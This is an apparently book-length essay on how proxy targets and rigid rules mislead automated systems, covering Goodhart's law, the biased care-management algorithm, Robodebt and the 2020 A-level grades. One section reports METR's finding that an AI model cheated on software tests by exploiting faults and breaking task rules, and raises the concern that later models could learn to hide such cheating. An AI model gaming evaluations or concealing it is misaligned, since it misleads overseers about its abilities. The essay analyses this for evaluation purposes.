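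Dantzig noticed the mistakes in his computed diets because he had to follow them. *Conversable Economist* points out that an incompletely stated problem can also produce results that are badly wrong but don't look strange. If a program refuses home care to the wrong claimants, for example, each refusal may look ordinary.

Some prisons have planned meals to provide adequate nutrients at minimum cost. *Applications of Stigler's Diet Problem* (Huiberts, 2026) describes one such project, which began in Pennsylvania's prisons in 1971. Its designer reported high success in 1975, and New York City's prisons started a similar programme. The paper also cites a 2020 report on American prison food, which dates a serious decline in quality to the 1970s and attributes it partly to central planning that supplied only the required nutrients. Of the prisoners who answered the report's questionnaire, 94%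 could not eat enough to feel full. That figure does not separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of small budgets. It also does not prove that the plans defeated their own purpose, since a prison whose only aim is cheap and adequate nutrition can achieve it while its prisoners stay hungry. However, if prisoners leave the food uneaten, the plan fails to provide even adequate nutrition.

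One remedy is to add the missing value to the objective. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* (1979) gives a method for estimating how much people like a food according to how often and how much of it they eat. A planner can then maximise enjoyment within a budget and the nutritional limits, though the plan accounts for taste only as far as the estimates capture it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

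People often change their behavior when somebody measures them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This is Goodhart's law. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits its more familiar form to Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

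Campbell's law similarly holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Suppose a school district rewards teachers for their pupils' test scores. If teachers coach pupils in test technique, scores rise without any rise in learning, as Goodhart's law would suggest. If the coaching also replaces lessons in history and science, the reward defeats its own purpose because pupils learn less than before. Campbell's law covers this damage as well.

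Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy can stop tracking a goal. In their basic model, a decision-maker has a goal *G* but can observe only a proxy *M*, and selects cases where *M* exceeds a threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart results from error in the proxy. Suppose patients' need for help averages 50 points, and a patient's score is her need plus a random error that averages zero. Need and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. Half the variation in scores then comes from error, so a patient who scores 80 has an expected need of only 65, and the other 15 points are expected error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

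This form is also the least harmful of the four. A patient who scores 60 has an expected need of 55, so high scorers still need more help on average, and choosing by score is better than choosing at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as the easiest to beat, because a statistician can use Bayes' theorem to discount high scores, as the calculation above does. Its example is a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubts that the original law was about this effect. The doubt is reasonable, because random error makes a system's results disappointing, but the system is self-defeating only if a more accurate way of choosing was available.

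*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the target and the real aim. Suppose patients recovering from knee surgery gain 10*x* − *x*² points of mobility from *x* sessions of physiotherapy a week. The hospital has records for one, two and three sessions, which produced gains of 9, 16 and 21 points. The best straight line adds six points per session and fits these results well. Scheduling software that relies on the line will predict a gain of about 63 points from ten sessions a week, when the true gain is zero and the best number of sessions is five. Faulty measurement can have the same effect. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer relate to storm damage as they did in ordinary weather.

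In *causal* Goodhart, the decision-maker changes a proxy that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose a job centre has 200 clients. Of the 100 who log in to its website every day, 60 find work within three months, compared with 30 of the other 100. Eagerness to work explains both the logins and the jobs. The records are accurate and nobody cheats, but the centre mistakes the logins for a cause. It makes a daily login compulsory and expects 120 clients to find work. Only 90 do, the same as before, or fewer if logging in takes time away from job-hunting. The centre also can no longer use logins to tell which clients are eager.

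*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. French officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* recounts how catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. If a catcher traps and kills 100 rats, the city pays for 100 tails and has 100 fewer rats. If he releases them without their tails, and later does the same to 500 of their young, the city pays for 600 tails and has 500 more rats. The catchers wanted the money, unlike people who come to adopt a metric as their own aim. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. The category does overlap with the others, since Manheim and Garrabrant accept that hostile or self-interested people can cause any of the other effects.

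The categories are still worth separating because they need different remedies. More careful measurement reduces regressional error but would not have helped the job centre, which needed an experiment. Neither remedy would have stopped the rat catchers, but the city could have stopped them by requiring whole carcasses, at least until someone began breeding rats to kill.

The damage done by optimising a measure also depends on the size of its largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. When the tail is long, so that very large discrepancies are not especially rare,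 optimising the measure can work against the goal. Dantzig's vinegar is an example. Most of the entries for his 500 foods may have been nearly right, but a program that searches for the highest value tends to pick the entry with an enormous error in its favour.

### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also be accurate about everything it measures and still omit part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this situation. In the paper's model, a person wants more of several features of the world, called attributes, but limited resources force a trade-off between them. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine increases that objective as far as resources allow.

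Their illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, but resources are limited, so the squares of the amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely difficult, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

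Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and the total value is 16. As the machine shifts resources towards the two attributes in its objective, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. If the designers checked the site at that point, they would find it better than before. But the objective, now at 10, can still increase, so the machine continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The objective and the total value are then both about 14.1, which is the maximum for the objective but leaves the total below its starting value of 16.

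Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible level. If some diversity remained, for example, the machine could raise its objective by removing it and spending the freed resources on revenue, so the state would not be final.

In the numerical example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so driving them to their lowest possible level causes only a limited loss. The main theorem identifies when the loss has no such limit. It requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, any fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually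 push total value below any given level. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete objective is not guaranteed to do so. Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition. For instance, it holds if the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, each additional unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

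Optimising an incomplete objective can help at first, as it did in the example, but the theorem does not predict how long the benefit would last in a real institution. The theorem assumes that nobody changes the objective or stops the machine. It also assumes that the omitted attributes compete for resources with the ones in the objective, which is true of a nurse's time but need not be true of her courtesy. A benefits program that scores each claim once against a threshold is not optimising indefinitely, although an agency that adjusts the program every year to reduce spending comes closer. The theorem is a mathematical result about omitted attributes, so it is also narrower than the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's argument about the limits of optimisation.

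Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to prevent the loss caused by an objective that omits things people value. The first is for the machine to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. This is hard because somebody has to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to revise the objective regularly so that it always contains the attributes they currently value most per unit of resources. This works for a while if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and if it never wastes resources. If it can waste them, it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

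Dantzig and his wife revised their model in much this way every evening. They had only one diet to check and could see at a glance that something was wrong with it. An agency that automates to reduce its staff may have nobody left to check the results.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Some American hospitals and insurers offer patients with complicated illnesses "high-risk care management", which provides a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. The service is expensive, so health systems use software to choose who will be offered it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used program's predictions, its input data and the patients' later medical records, a combination that researchers outside a company rarely have.

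The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the service and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

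Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, more anaemia and worse kidney function at equal scores, so the gap did not depend on how doctors had counted diagnoses.

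This happened because the hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the forecasts would have found almost nothing wrong.

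Costs and needs differ because a sick person costs money only when she receives care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, discrimination by doctors and mistrust of medicine. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they had a Black doctor. Because the program scored patients by predicted cost, Black patients' lower costs gave them lower scores. Predicting costs accurately made the program inaccurate about needs, so more accurate cost forecasts would not have corrected the error.

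For one estimate of the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically identify from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap in health, not the results of a program that a hospital could install, because the swaps used information about each patient's actual health.

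To test the effect of changing the target, the researchers trained three new programs in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions program accounted for less of all spending, 12.1% compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the total-cost program, but that difference matters little to a hospital that wants to find sick people.

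Doctors corrected very little of the problem. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%. Asking a person to review a program's recommendation is therefore a weak safeguard when the program already determines which files the person sees and in what order.

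The program served its medical aim poorly, and it was also a doubtful way to save money. Predicting costs can be defended on the grounds that the service exists partly to reduce them. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable on its face, and the whole industry made it. But they point out that care management saves money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

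The experiments used past records, so they do not show that patients chosen by the new programs would have become healthier. The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for what the hospital wants to know, which is how much each patient would benefit from extra nurses. The hospital assumes that the sickest patients would benefit most, but some may be too sick for a care team to help, while a patient with one badly managed condition might gain a great deal.

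### Evidence since 2019

Later research has looked for ways to detect a bad target before a hospital relies on it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes a question about whether a target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. It also describes a program for predicting strokes in which accidental injury, sinusitis and colon cancer screening were significant predictors. These identify people who see doctors often but are not relevant to having a stroke, and such a program may work less well for people who don't see doctors often.

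A checklist question helps only if somebody can answer it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, published in 2026, argues that cost would have passed the standard tests of validity as a target, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of the use of care. The tests do not establish whether use is an acceptable substitute for need among people with unequal access. Answering that requires knowledge of how patients come to receive care, including the roles of transport, insurance and trust, rather than knowledge of statistics.

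A statistical warning may still be possible. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method called AEquity on the choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets. The paper reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the target that produced the least bias. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital could compare targets with a small sample before building anything. But the researchers tested this part of the method on a problem whose answer was already known, and the method can only compare targets that somebody has thought of and recorded.

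Changing the target may not be the only way to fix such a program. In 2024 *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* used the same care-management case to investigate how the choice of inputs affects which patients a program identifies. Suppose a patient lives far from a clinic and therefore sees a doctor less often. Including her distance makes the forecast of her costs more accurate, but lowers her score even though she is no healthier. When the target is a poor proxy, more information can make a program better at predicting the wrong thing. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary of the original study, emphasises a more modest change, considering health status alongside spending. The developer must then decide how much weight to give each, which records of past costs cannot determine.

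### A test score that depends on how one counts cheating

Developers and governments also use proxies to judge AI models. METR, an organisation that tests these models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The real aim is to learn what a model could do outside the test, including whether it could carry out AI research without human help.

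In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR uses "cheating" to mean raising a score by exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. The word describes the behaviour and need not imply that the model meant to do wrong. METR also believes that the rate of cheating depends partly on how prompts and instructions are worded.

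The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts. It usually counts them as failures, which gave 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

Each way of scoring a cheated attempt has a defect. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempt left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the set take a person 16 hours or more.

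The choice also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the company's Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR had estimated at least 16 hours. The highest figure would put it far ahead of both. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, based on further test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

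METR was somewhat reassured that it had caught the cheating, since testers who can detect minor misconduct may well detect worse. It added that it could become more worried if it detected much less cheating in later models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The number of detected cases is a proxy for how much a model cheats, so a developer who trained a model to reduce that number could end up with an honest model or one that hides its cheating better. METR considers it impossible to rule out hidden cheating in an ordinary pre-release test without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

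## General rules applied to individual cases

A developer can choose a good target and measure it accurately, and the system can still make an unreasonable decision about a particular person. Rules and predictions apply to classes of people, such as claimants over 65 or pupils at a certain school, and a rule that suits almost everyone in a class may ignore a difference that matters for one member. Long before computers, officials dealt with this problem through discretion, the freedom to decide a case on its particulars within the rules.

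### Discretion at the counter

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public in person and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that they make public policy as well as carry it out, because their decisions and routines determine what citizens receive.

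Detailed rules do not remove this freedom. Lipsky observed that the regulations of most American welfare departments were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so workers could follow only the most basic ones consistently. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law, so they had to choose whom to arrest. Zacka (2018), a political theorist, did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States and found that staff there also had considerable discretion, because their directives were often vague or conflicting.

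Lipsky gave several reasons why managers cannot simply abolish discretion. Some situations are too complicated for written instructions, as when a police officer intervenes in a hostile encounter. Other tasks require workers to respond to the individual. Uniform sentencing might make courts more consistent, but people also want a sentence to reflect the circumstances of the offence. Lipsky added that discretion supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. These effects may explain why discretion survives, but they are not evidence that it improves decisions.

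In Lipsky's account, workers with huge caseloads cannot treat everybody as an individual, so they sort people into types and develop shortcuts. Some shortcuts are fair, but workers may also give in to favouritism and stereotyping. Prison guards, for instance, filed damaging reports on inmates they judged guilty of "silent insolence", which could be just a dirty look. Lipsky wrote that reformers alternate between limiting discretion for the sake of impartiality and expanding it for the sake of compassion, and that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". In the Netherlands, the office that awarded student grants was already close to leaving them to machines.

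### From the counter to the system's designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the history of that office. Its officials originally decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a scholarship. They knew most of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

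Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Standard letters required standard categories of decision, which in turn required a standard assessment and a fixed list of facts to collect. Automating one step therefore reduced officials' discretion in the steps before it. By the early 1980s they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and from then on an official considered an application only if the student objected to the result. Ten years later students had begun to enter their own data, so the jobs of the clerks who typed in the forms were disappearing too.

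Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could later consider why he had been speeding. A new system then replaced criminal proceedings with fixed administrative penalties, and a central agency began turning camera records into fines without human intervention. At first, the agency's penalty notices did not include its telephone number. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver established that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not permit this.

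Bovens and Zouridis distinguish screen-level bureaucracies, where staff decide with and through a computer, from system-level bureaucracies, where the computer handles routine cases alone. In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion passes to the software designers, lawyers and technical staff who define vague terms and decide which databases to link. For example, the designers of the student grants software built in their own reading of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court did not accept. Such a misreading affects every applicant, but a single correction can fix it for all of them. Bovens and Zouridis see the designers' power mainly as a problem of political control, because they are in effect drafting general rules that a legislature should oversee.

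They also acknowledge large gains. Software cannot look out of the window to see who came by car, so this cannot influence its decisions, and research they cite found that expert systems greatly improved the legal quality of decisions. But legal quality means that decisions follow the rules. A driver who speeds past a spot where a sign has fallen down may receive a fine that is legally correct but still unreasonable.

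An agency can also stop considering individuals without using a computer. The legal scholar Terry Carney, in his chapter of *Automated States* (edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023), describes how Australia changed its test for a disability pension in the 1990s. Officials had previously asked whether each applicant was 85% incapable of work. Under the new test, they scored the applicant's impairment from a table and considered whether people with that class of impairment could do any job anywhere in the country. This and related changes greatly reduced the number of people who qualified. The new test was easier to administer consistently and to automate, but the rule itself caused the loss of attention to the individual.

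### Cases that nobody foresaw

Legislators and designers cannot foresee every case, so somebody has to decide how their rules apply to the cases they missed. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, argue that people and software do this at different times. An official can notice that a case is unfamiliar, consider what the rule is for and adjust her interpretation before she decides. Developers of a trained program use past examples to set the boundary between acceptance and refusal in advance, and the program classifies the new case by that boundary, sometimes with high confidence. The boundary changes only after somebody has noticed a mistake and retrained the program, by which time the person affected has already received a decision.

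Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008 mothers protested when the company acted against photographs of them breastfeeding, and Facebook made an exception. Its moderators then had to decide whether the exception covered a baby who was not feeding, or an older child or adult who was. They debated these questions as the photographs came in. A program trained to detect nudity would instead remove or keep each photograph according to the boundary it had already learned.

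The comparison slightly overstates how well the human moderators did. The mothers protested because Facebook had already acted against their pictures, so it too learned from its mistakes only after making them. Officials may fail to reconsider a rule even when they know all the facts. The American naturalization bureau knew why Bernt Balchen had been in Antarctica, and still ruled that he had broken his period of residence. An official has the opportunity to think again before deciding, but she may not take it, or her superiors may not allow it.

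An agency could create a similar opportunity by having its software refer unusual cases to a person. This works only if the data show that a case is unusual. The amputee's assessor entered "none" for foot problems, as an assessor would for someone with healthy feet, so no program could have identified the amputee as an exception from that field alone.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also treated very different people alike, though not because its designers had failed to foresee an unusual case. Carney blames the scheme on a rush to digital administration and on failures of governance, design, ethics and law, rather than on automation as such. Centrelink, which pays Australian benefits, had used computers for decades, and he credits its early systems with considerable savings and with preventing some of the worst errors as the agency lost experienced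 staff.

A claimant's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for longer periods, usually a year. The scheme compared those figures with what claimants had reported to Centrelink. If the two did not match and the claimant did not supply other evidence, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and raised a debt for the difference.

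A simplified example shows how this created debts. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. A claimant may earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. If she earns *y* dollars in a fortnight, where *y* is between 100 and 1,100, her benefit is

500 − 0.5(*y* − 100)

and above A$1,100 she gets nothing.

A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports that she has no income and receives A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in total. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights, so her income for the year is A$26,000. The software averages this over all 26 fortnights and gets A$1,000 a fortnight, an income that would entitle her to only A$50. It therefore calculates that she should have received 13 × A$50, or A$650, while she was out of work. The agency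 demands the other A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer when income is steady, and occasionally it errs in the claimant's favour. A claimant who earns nothing in one fortnight and A$200 in the next is entitled to A$500 and then A$450. Her average income is A$100 a fortnight, which would entitle her to A$500 both times. The method was therefore inaccurate, not just strict, and it was least accurate for people who moved in and out of work, as many people on unemployment benefits do.

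Robodebt is weak evidence against rigid rules, though it is often cited as a warning about them. The law already had a calculable rule, to count each fortnight's income in that fortnight, and the scheme substituted another. A clerk or a program that applied the legal rule to the woman's payslips would have found no debt. In Weber's terms, the scheme failed as formal rationality, whether or not it served a good purpose. It was also unreasonable towards her, since the agency had no answer to the fact that she had been out of work when it paid her.

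She could in principle have corrected the calculation. Centrelink staff had previously investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for the details. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find payslips or bank records, sometimes several years old. If a claimant could not find them or never saw the letter, the agency treated her as if she had earned the average. This reversed the burden of proof, because claimants now had to prove that they did not owe the money.

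Claimants also found it hard to see what they were disputing. According to Carney, Centrelink's debt calculations were full of acronyms because their designers wanted to make data entry convenient for staff. He contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student welfare programme in which case officers explained their calculations and let people correct wrong information immediately. Independent tribunal members could understand Centrelink's calculations, but tribunals corrected only 0.05% of the errors in Robodebt cases and helped only people with the resources to pursue a complaint. Carney accuses the government of gaming the tribunals, whose rulings against individual debts did not stop the scheme.

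The Federal Court case that stopped the scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded that averaged income alone could not lawfully establish that Deanna Amato owed a debt. In 2021 the same court approved the settlement of a class action on behalf of the scheme's targets. The government had claimed nearly A$1.8 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. It cancelled the unlawful debts, repaid what it had collected and added A$112 million in compensation. When ministers announced the scheme in the 2015 budget, they expected the tougher checks to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

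The judge, Bernard Murphy, called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration" and thought its faults should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers responsible. A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes agreed in July 2023, calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. Officials could therefore have recognised the error before software applied it to hundreds of thousands of people.

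The Royal Commission's evidence about what officials had known led to a further claim for compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle the claim, subject to the court's approval. Earlier that year the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had at first declined to act, announced an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

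### The A-level grades of 2020

In 2020, England's exam regulator applied the rule it had announced, and the problem was the rule itself. English pupils usually take A-levels at 18, and universities choose applicants largely by their grades. The government cancelled the exams that year because of the coronavirus pandemic, so schools gave each pupil an estimated grade in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest.

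Teachers' estimated grades would have raised the share of entries with an A or A*, the two highest grades, from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. The exams regulator, Ofqual, wanted grades to mean roughly what they had meant in other years. For larger classes, its statistical model therefore used only teachers' rankings of their pupils, not the estimated grades. The model took the school's recent grades in the subject, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades to pupils in rank order.

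Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for chemistry and its adjusted record allows no As, eight Bs and twelve Cs. The pupil her teachers rank first gets a B, even if she is the best chemist the school has ever had. Neither her own work nor her teachers' opinion of it can raise her grade above a B. The regulator could explain her grade only by saying that earlier pupils at her school had not earned As.

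The same calculation works well for the national total. In 100 such schools with 2,000 chemistry pupils between them, five pupils might have earned an A in the exam. If every school's record allows no As, the model's total is wrong by five in 2,000, or a quarter of a percentage point. Schools whose pupils are weaker than their predecessors will produce errors in the opposite direction, so the national total may be even more accurate. But an A wrongly given to one pupil does not compensate another who wrongly received a B, so a model can be very accurate about the distribution of grades and still give some pupils grades that nobody can justify to them.

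Ofqual used teachers' estimates for the smallest classes because a few past results are a poor guide to future ones. This was statistically sensible, but it let generous estimates stand in small classes, which were more common in private schools.

When pupils received their results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades in England were lower than the teachers' estimates. Many of the estimates were too high, so that figure does not measure the model's errors. After protests, the government announced on 17 August that pupils would receive their teachers' estimates, or the model's grade if it was higher. The decision satisfied pupils who had lost university places, but it put pupils with cautious teachers at a disadvantage when competing against pupils with generous ones. It also left some universities with more successful applicants than places.

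The two cases therefore call for different remedies. In Robodebt, the relevant facts were in payslips and bank records, and the agency could have looked for them. In 2020, no model or official could have determined how a particular pupil would have done in an exam she never sat. The government could have held some form of test, or asked universities to rely less on grades that year. A pupil could more easily have accepted a grade based on her own work, even if the evidence was poor, than one based on good evidence about other people.

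### The argument for removing discretion

Teachers' estimates also depended on judgement, and people who have no influence over an official may reasonably prefer a machine. Carney describes a 2021 proposal by the administrators of Australia's disability insurance scheme to replace caseworkers' reading of medical reports with standard scores, which would then generate one of 400 template budgets. Critics called it "robo-planning" and feared smaller, less suitable packages of support, and the administrators shelved the plan. But one aim of the plan was to help applicants who lacked good recent medical reports. A caseworker who studies each applicant's evidence carefully may still favour those who can obtain the best evidence.

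In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) turn this kind of concern into a general argument that automated decisions can make people freer and more equal. They start from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere intentionally in her choices. A slave with a kind master is not free, because her life still depends on his will. Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

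The rule of law reduces domination by controlling what officials may do. But laws need interpretation, and when a law lets the police search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", the citizen still depends on the officer's will. Pettit thinks such discretion is harmless if people can contest decisions, punish abuses, and have good reason to trust officials. He also requires that citizens have equal democratic influence over the laws and that the laws rest on reasons all can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that when an officer searches someone against her will, she is subject to his power even if his motives are good. They add that Pettit's conditions, especially trust, are hard to meet in practice.

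They propose software as an alternative. A program has no will, so it cannot dominate anybody in Pettit's sense. It applies the same criteria to everyone, and flattery does not change the result. If the criteria are public, people can also plan around them. The Dutch student whom the head of department saw arriving by car could have gained from such a system.

One objection is that the program carries out its designer's will, and Bovens and Zouridis's account of designers' discretion supports this. Sparks and Jayaram answer that people are better off under a general decision made in advance than under a fresh decision about each of them, because they at least know where they stand. But they accept that full freedom requires more. The people's representatives, or their delegates, must put the system in place, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must give weight only to factors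 that everyone can accept. A bank's lending program would not meet these conditions, since it serves the bankers' interests.

Robodebt breached these conditions, so it does not refute an argument that depends on them. The law did not permit its calculation, and few claimants could contest the result effectively. However, Sparks and Jayaram object to official discretion partly because Pettit's safeguards are so difficult to secure, and Robodebt is evidence that governments find this just as difficult for software. Their comparison is fair only if it judges both programs and officials as they actually operate, or both as they would operate if well controlled.

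Some of Pettit's critics think that a system can dominate people without a dominator by giving them a lower status, as a caste system does even if no upper-caste member acts on a whim. Sparks and Jayaram respond that software can also help to remove unequal status because, unlike an official, a program has no ends of its own to serve by interpreting a rule in bad faith. But rules can create a lower status by themselves. An agency that presumes a debt until the claimant disproves it has put her in an inferior position, even if no official bears her ill will.

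Sparks and Jayaram are also uneasy about one consequence of their proposal. People can blame an official who treats them badly, and the official may feel the blame and reconsider. They cannot sensibly resent a program, and its designers may claim they could not have foreseen the case. Even a perfectly just prison sentence might be disturbing if a machine imposed it. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether losing someone to blame matters enough to justify keeping officials' discretion, since citizens could still criticise an automated system without blaming it. Their unease is about the relationship between citizens and officials, so it would remain even if software made better decisions.

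### What caseworkers do with discretion

Germany's unemployment benefit system is a useful test because it automated the arithmetic and left most of the judgement to staff. *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare* (Well, Currie and Stewart) examines ALLEGRO, the software that job centres have used since 2014 to calculate a means-tested benefit. Staff enter a claimant's circumstances, ALLEGRO calculates the payment, and staff check the result, sometimes with a colleague. German law requires officials to establish each claimant's circumstances, so staff have to decide questions such as whether a claimant's flat is larger than she needs. A claimant who disagrees can argue her case in person.

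Well and colleagues concluded that the software did not impose undue burdens by removing human discretion. Yet the claimants they interviewed did have complaints, mostly about people. Documents had gone missing, and staff had pressed them not to apply for support to which they were entitled. Staff also decided whether to cut the benefits of people who missed appointments or wrote too few job applications, and could withhold the whole payment. When customs officers suspected a claimant of working illegally, the job centre would start calling her to interviews at short notice. A business consultant considered the tactic useful because people gave up the benefit after two or three calls. Some may have been hiding jobs, but others could have tired of the calls.

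This is a problem for anyone who expects human discretion to protect claimants, but the evidence is limited. The study rests on documents and six interviews from 2019, two of them with claimants, and Well and colleagues offer hypotheses rather than firm findings. The agency did not let them interview its software developers. About a third of German municipalities did not use the agency's software, so even a larger study of ALLEGRO would not describe the whole country.

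Elsewhere, staff have worked to recover discretion they lost to software. Carney reports that Ontario introduced welfare software partly to curb what officials saw as excessive generosity. The software took over authoritative legal decisions from caseworkers, who devised complicated workarounds to regain much of their former freedom. A workaround may help a claimant whose situation fits none of the menu options. But it also brings back the dependence on a particular official's goodwill that Sparks and Jayaram want to remove, and that dependence is now harder to see because the official records show an automated decision.

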